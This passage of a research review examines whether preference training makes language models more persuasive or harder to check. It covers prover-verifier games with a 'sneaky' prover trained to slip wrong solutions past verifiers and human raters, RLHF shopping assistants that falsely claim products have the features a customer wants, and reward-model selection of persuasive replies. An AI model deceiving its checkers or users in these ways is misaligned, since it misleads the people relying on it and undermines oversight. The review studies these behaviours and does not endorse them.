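To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues added a "verifier", a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power as pretraining the "prover", the model that wrote the solutions. The prover learned two roles at the same time. Training rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it was in the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when it was in the "sneaky" role.

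In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against that verifier and added its new solutions, including those that had fooled the verifier, to the next verifier's training data.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Any other solution earns −1. Take four solutions with an average score of 0.5:

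| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 1.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.1 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Right but muddled | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Obviously wrong | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately gave a helpful solution that was right but muddled a lower reward than one that was wrong but convincing. They also tried a rule that put correctness first, but the helpful and sneaky solutions then quickly developed different styles, so a verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the maths.

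The verifier's size mattered too. When the verifier was ten times smaller, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions were again hard to read.

The sneaky solutions became much subtler. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade a boy had left, included speculation that relatives had pressured him into selling it. In a later one, two flatmates needed paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covered 400. The solution gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, an error that a rater without a calculator could easily miss. It then rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps followed correctly, so each flatmate's share came to $100 instead of $75.

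### How the raters did

Kirchner and colleagues published raters' accuracy by round only as graphs, so the table gives the direction of each change and not the percentages.

| Solutions | Raters and time limit | Change in raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewarded only for correct answers | 75 people, 45 seconds | Fell between the start, step 3,000 and step 7,000 |
| Helpful role | 75 people, 45 seconds | Rose over the rounds, ending about level with the original model |
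| Sneaky role | 10 people, 1 minute | Fairly high at first, then fell over the rounds |
| Model rewarded only for the verifier's score | 10 people, 1 minute | No significant change over three rounds |

Raters became more accurate at checking helpful solutions from one round to the next, but by the end they were only about as accurate as they had been with the model from before all this training. The model did solve many more problems without becoming harder to check. However, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful model's accuracy at 60%, against 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

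The results for the sneaky role come from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Its ten raters judged the rounds in order over about a month. If they got better with practice, the true fall in accuracy was larger than the measured one, but if they got tired or bored, that could have caused some or all of the measured fall.

The last row of the table provides a rough check for general fatigue, which should have lowered accuracy on both kinds of solution. The same raters judged the solutions in that row during the same pilot, also with earlier rounds first, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. But with ten raters and three rounds, the pilot could have missed a moderate drop, so this result only makes fatigue a less likely explanation.

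### Why both extra models are useful

A study that finds no increase in false approval is convincing only if it would have detected one. The sneaky model can serve as a test of this because its training rewarded errors that slip past a checker. People did get worse at judging its solutions, and since most of those solutions were wrong, raters probably approved more errors. Wen's study had no deliberately deceptive model for comparison, but it hardly needed one because it found an increase.

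The main study by Kirchner and colleagues didn't include the sneaky solutions, which came from the one model whose training rewarded deception. Its 75 raters had a shorter time limit and were randomly assigned solutions. Including the sneaky solutions would have shown how large an effect that design could detect.

Raters of the correctness-only model became less accurate, even though no part of its reward came from a person or an imitation of one. If a preference-trained model had produced the same fall, readers might have mistakenly blamed the preferences.

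In Wen's experiment, false approval rose much less for the control trained on correct answers than for the models trained with flawed rewards. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because the reward for Wen's programming control covered all the work that raters judged, while OpenAI's correctness-only reward covered only the final number, so the reasoning before it could get worse.

In the OpenAI study, the model rewarded only for the verifier's score comes closest to ordinary preference training, because it learned to get high scores from a trained judge whether or not its answers were correct. In each round, the researchers kept training it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. This shows how badly a small judge can fail, but not how often the model would have fooled people compared with the original model, because the pilot compared the rounds only with one another.

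### A follow-up without raters

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" learns only to get the right answer. A "translator" must then rewrite the solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI's, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model served as both solver and translator. On 1,024 school maths problems, the trained solver got 57.0% right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A model trained with their version of OpenAI's method got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee suggest this may partly be because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

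The translator's solutions became shorter and better organised over the rounds, but Kim and Lee ran no human experiment, so it isn't clear that people would find them easier to judge. A human study would also need to look closely at the incorrect solutions. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and people might be more likely to accept a wrong answer if the explanation is tidy than if it is messy.

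### Simulated shoppers and real ones

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also claims that preference training makes models both more pleasing and more misleading. It compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF in a simulated shop, where the assistant had access to each product's features but the customer saw only the prices. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. Before RLHF, the model correctly answered that two of the three microwaves had one and that the listing for the cheapest didn't specify. After RLHF, it answered that all three did and recommended the cheapest.

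When a product lacked the feature that the customer wanted, the Llama 3 model claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the listing didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating also rose, to more than 80%.

*Machine Bullshit* doesn't state who gave those ratings, but the rise in satisfaction was almost certainly measured with a simulated evaluator, not people. The RLHF models came from an earlier project by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which another model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and supplied the preferences. The 1,500 people who took part in the studies for *Machine Bullshit* instead helped check an AI judge's labels for misleading language, and they barely agreed with one another about what counted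 as misleading.

*RLHS* includes a study of human shoppers that makes good use of known outcomes. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B using ratings from a simulated customer. For one version, the customer rated the conversation immediately, as in ordinary RLHF. For the other, the customer first learned whether the product met its needs. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other and rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers next found out whether the product had the feature they needed. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

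| Measure | Rated straight away in training | Rated after the outcome in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average first rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1.

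Shoppers first gave the two models almost identical ratings, although one model left them much worse off. A blinded comparison that collected only those first ratings would have missed the difference. The known answer was the product's list of features, which shoppers couldn't see until after they had decided.

However, no shoppers used the original model, from before this training. The study therefore shows that the two training methods affected people differently, but not that the ordinary method made the model worse for them. In the simulations, customers' benefit did fall as their satisfaction rose. Another 100 shoppers using the original model would have tested whether the same was true of people.

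### Little evidence about current models

The newest models Zhou and colleagues tested systematically date from 2023. The team later collected examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they describe these examples as anecdotal, and those models are now old too.

More recent human experiments have mostly varied the content of a model's answers rather than its training. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This fits Wen's results, in which preference training removed contradictions that had alerted raters to mistakes. But the experiment didn't compare models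 before and after preference training, so it can't show how often training has this effect.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had human raters compare a leading current model with its version from before preference training, then checked their verdicts against gold labels. Outsiders could run a similar study on an open model family such as Olmo 3. School arithmetic would no longer work as a test, because capable models make too few mistakes on it for researchers to measure a false positive rate. The questions would have to be hard enough that the models often get them wrong, and each would need a reliable gold label, which for the hardest questions means paying experts.

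## Studies that measured changed opinions

Some researchers measure whether people's opinions change instead of asking them to judge a model's answers, because a person can praise an answer without changing their mind, or criticize it and still be influenced. The researchers ask for a person's opinion, have the person read a text or talk to a model, and then ask for the opinion again.

### Opinion change as an outcome

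Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign each person to discuss the policy with the reference model or the trained model, or to chat with a model about something unrelated. If average support afterwards in the three groups is 59, 62 and 52, the reference model moved opinion by 7 points and the trained model by 10, so training added 3. The third group, the control, shows how far answers drift when people answer the same question twice.

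Participants in this design don't judge whether answers are good, so a shift in their standards for approval can't affect the results. Each person sees answers from only one model, which removes order effects and contrast between the two. People may still guess that the researchers hope to change their minds, and answer accordingly. That could inflate both models' effects relative to the control, but it should matter less in comparisons between the models.

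Measuring how much an opinion changed doesn't show whether the change was warranted. If someone's confidence that bread keeps longer in the fridge falls from 80% to 30%, a gold label shows that they were right to reconsider. But there is no gold label for whether Britain should cut its net carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more. A 10-point change on that question could come from a good argument or an invented statistic.

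*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's opinions change after they talk to a model with how they change in deliberative polls, in which participants answer questions about an issue, study and discuss it, and then answer again. A match would be mildly reassuring about the model's influence, but the poll participants could be mistaken, and a model could lead users to the same conclusions with bad arguments.

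### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The largest study of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 42,357 people in Britain, some of whom took part more than once, giving 76,977 participations in total. The researchers told 19 models to persuade people of one of 707 political positions without revealing that aim. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their support for the position, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences.

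The second experiment tested two ways of making Llama 3.1 more persuasive, separately and together, at two model sizes. For the reference models, the researchers fine-tuned raw Llama models on 100,000 ordinary conversations, with no preference training.

To make the models more persuasive, the researchers fine-tuned them to imitate 9,270 conversations from the first experiment. They picked conversations after which people's opinions had moved further than expected from their starting views and backgrounds.

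The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, Llama wrote 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. The table gives the opinion change compared with the control group, in points out of 100.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
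| Reference model | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Persuasive fine-tuning | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model chooses replies | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Averaged over the two model sizes, the reward model added 2.32 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. With the reward model, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

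The training data may explain why fine-tuning did poorly. People's opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the conversation, so the conversations with the largest unexplained changes probably included many where the arguments had little to do with the change. The reward model learned from unsuccessful conversations too, which makes it easier to distinguish good arguments from chance.

The reward model picked the best of 12 replies that Llama had written unaided, and did not retrain Llama. This limits how far the output can drift from the original model. The KL divergence per reply is at most ln 12 − 11/12, or about 1.6 nats. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, towards text that it would almost never have produced before.

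Selection also helps only if the candidates differ. If their persuasiveness follows a normal curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point and the reward model's scores correlate at 0.5 with actual persuasiveness. The expected gain is then 1.63 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.8 points per reply. Halving the standard deviation would halve the gain.

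Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that low variation may be why the reward model helped commercial models less. In the second experiment, it made no detectable difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (−0.08 points). In the third, it chose among 20 replies and added 0.80 points across two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The average effect over both experiments was 0.63 points.

### Differences between developers' own versions

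The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, more than the 3.2 points the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. They say the two versions differ only in the training after pretraining. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to confirm this or to show how much of the gap came from preference training.

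An open model allows a cleaner comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the raw version of Qwen1.5-72B on their dataset of ordinary conversations and also tested the chat version that its developer, Alibaba, had made from the same raw model. Their version moved opinion by 6.3 points and Alibaba's by 8.7. The 2.4-point gap has a margin of error of about 1.5, so Alibaba's training probably made the model more persuasive than theirs did. But Alibaba's training used different example answers in addition to any preference training. The effects of the two can't be separated without Alibaba's own SFT model as the baseline.

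The researchers measured these effects immediately after the conversation. In one part of the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 points and a 200-word message from it by 6.1. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0. Some of the change lasted, so it is unlikely that participants were only being polite. However, conversation had lost almost all of its advantage over the message. The researchers did not repeat the one-month follow-up for the reward model, so its extra 2.3 points might also have faded.

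### More persuasion, usually with less accuracy

To check accuracy, the team used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. The team counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. The table shows how each change affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

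| Change | Opinion change | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive fine-tuning, Llama | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Reward model, Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model, commercial models, second experiment | −0.1 (could be chance) | −1.2 (could be chance) |
| Reward model, commercial models, third experiment | +0.8 | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

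Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy". This conclusion is too strong for the commercial models in the third experiment, where the reward model increased persuasion without a detectable loss of accuracy. The other two increases in the table fit the conclusion.

Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence. With that instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

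False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama to use made-up information, its share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary facts-and-evidence instruction, but persuasion did not rise. This is a weak test because accuracy changed so little. But across the other conditions, inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models may make more mistakes when they try to supply more facts.

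The number of claims doesn't fully explain the reward model's success. Using the reward model added 1.15 claims per Llama conversation. Across different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32-point effect. The reward model may also have favoured better-chosen facts, a more suitable tone or replies that dealt with the participant's objections.

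### A preference stage that added nothing detectable

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) retrained a model on preferences. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Participants read a text on each of ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and rated their agreement with the text's position before and after reading it. The control group read a single sentence stating the position. The other four groups read arguments that a model had tailored to their background and values.

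| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Single sentence (control) | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation then added 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error is about 0.21, so the true effect could be a gain of 0.2 or a small loss. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the two models to be equally persuasive.

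The preference method was identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO. Training looks at how much the probability of the preferred argument has risen compared with that of the rejected one:

gap = ln(p_trained / p_reference) for the preferred argument − ln(p_trained / p_reference) for the rejected argument

penalty = (gap − 1/(2τ))²

DPO always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected arguments, while IPO sets a fixed target for that gap. With τ = 0.5, the target is 1, which means the ratio of the preferred argument's probability to the rejected one's should become about 2.7 times what it was before training.

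The preference optimisation stage was small. Its preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the persuasive fine-tuning, so they contained little the model hadn't already seen. Preference optimisation went through its data three times, compared with ten for fine-tuning, and used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at least ten times lower. To choose the settings, the researchers had another model check the output for coherence but not persuasiveness, so a setting that barely changed the model would have passed.

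The team also started from an unusual model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that someone had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still wouldn't write persuasive text on demand, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it did. The study therefore measured the gain from persuasive fine-tuning against a model that had learned to write like those websites, and a normal SFT model might have left less room for improvement.

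Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, which they call an oversight. They say they settled the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, but readers can't verify that. The fine-tuning result has a p-value of 0.006 and would remain significant after a standard correction for the three planned tests, so the missing preregistration is not the study's most serious problem.

A bigger concern is that the paper's two analyses disagree. Preference optimisation made the texts 0.121 less persuasive for people with middling initial opinions, according to the supplementary analysis, but 0.007 more persuasive according to the group averages. The −0.121 is close to the difference between GPT-4 and the fine-tuned model, −0.124. The supplementary figure for GPT-4 against the control, 0.127, is also close to the 0.129 by which the preference-optimised model beat the control.

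One of the analyses may therefore have swapped the labels for GPT-4 and the preference-optimised model. The main result stands if the error is in the supplementary analysis, but if it is in the main analysis, preference optimisation erased the gain from fine-tuning. The second possibility is worth checking because GPT-4 reportedly did no better than a single sentence, which is surprising when a short message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6 points in the British study. Other researchers could settle the question with the public data.

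### Why one step worked and the other did not

If the main result is right, the amount and freshness of the data probably explain much of the difference. The British reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations and then compared new replies for each participant at every turn. It was also a version of GPT-4o, so Llama's replies may have benefited from being judged by a stronger model. IPO could only use arguments that the model had already been trained on, and readers saw one finished text per issue.

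Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have left little for preference optimisation to add. That could be true of their data, but it didn't hold in the British study, where the reward model added 2.1 points to the larger Llama whether or not the model had already been fine-tuned for persuasion.

The smaller study, with about 175 people per group, may also have missed a real effect. The reward model's modest gain of 2.32 points, measured in nearly 20,000 people, is about 0.15 standard deviations after adjusting for their initial opinions. An effect of that size would fall within the margin of error around the smaller study's estimate of d = 0.03, so the two results don't contradict each other. The comparison is rough because Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's answers over ten issues, which reduces random variation.

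Both studies used models that had been told or trained to persuade, and the preference data recorded how far people's opinions moved, not which answers they liked. Neither study therefore tested ordinary preference training, which would produce similar effects only if the answers people approve of also tend to change their minds.

In the British data, participants who talked to a Llama model whose replies the reward model had chosen rated the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" 3.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, although a smaller share of the claims was accurate. They may have learned more. If a conversation goes from 5 claims at 76% accuracy to 6.15 at 74%, the number of accurate claims rises from 3.8 to about 4.6, and the number of inaccurate ones from 1.2 to 1.6. The rating doesn't measure which of those claims participants believed.

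A direct test would have an SFT model and its preference-trained successor answer factual questions instead of arguing for a position. Participants would state their confidence in the correct answer before and after reading one model's reply. Researchers could then use gold labels to measure separately how far right answers moved people towards the truth and how far wrong answers moved them away from it.
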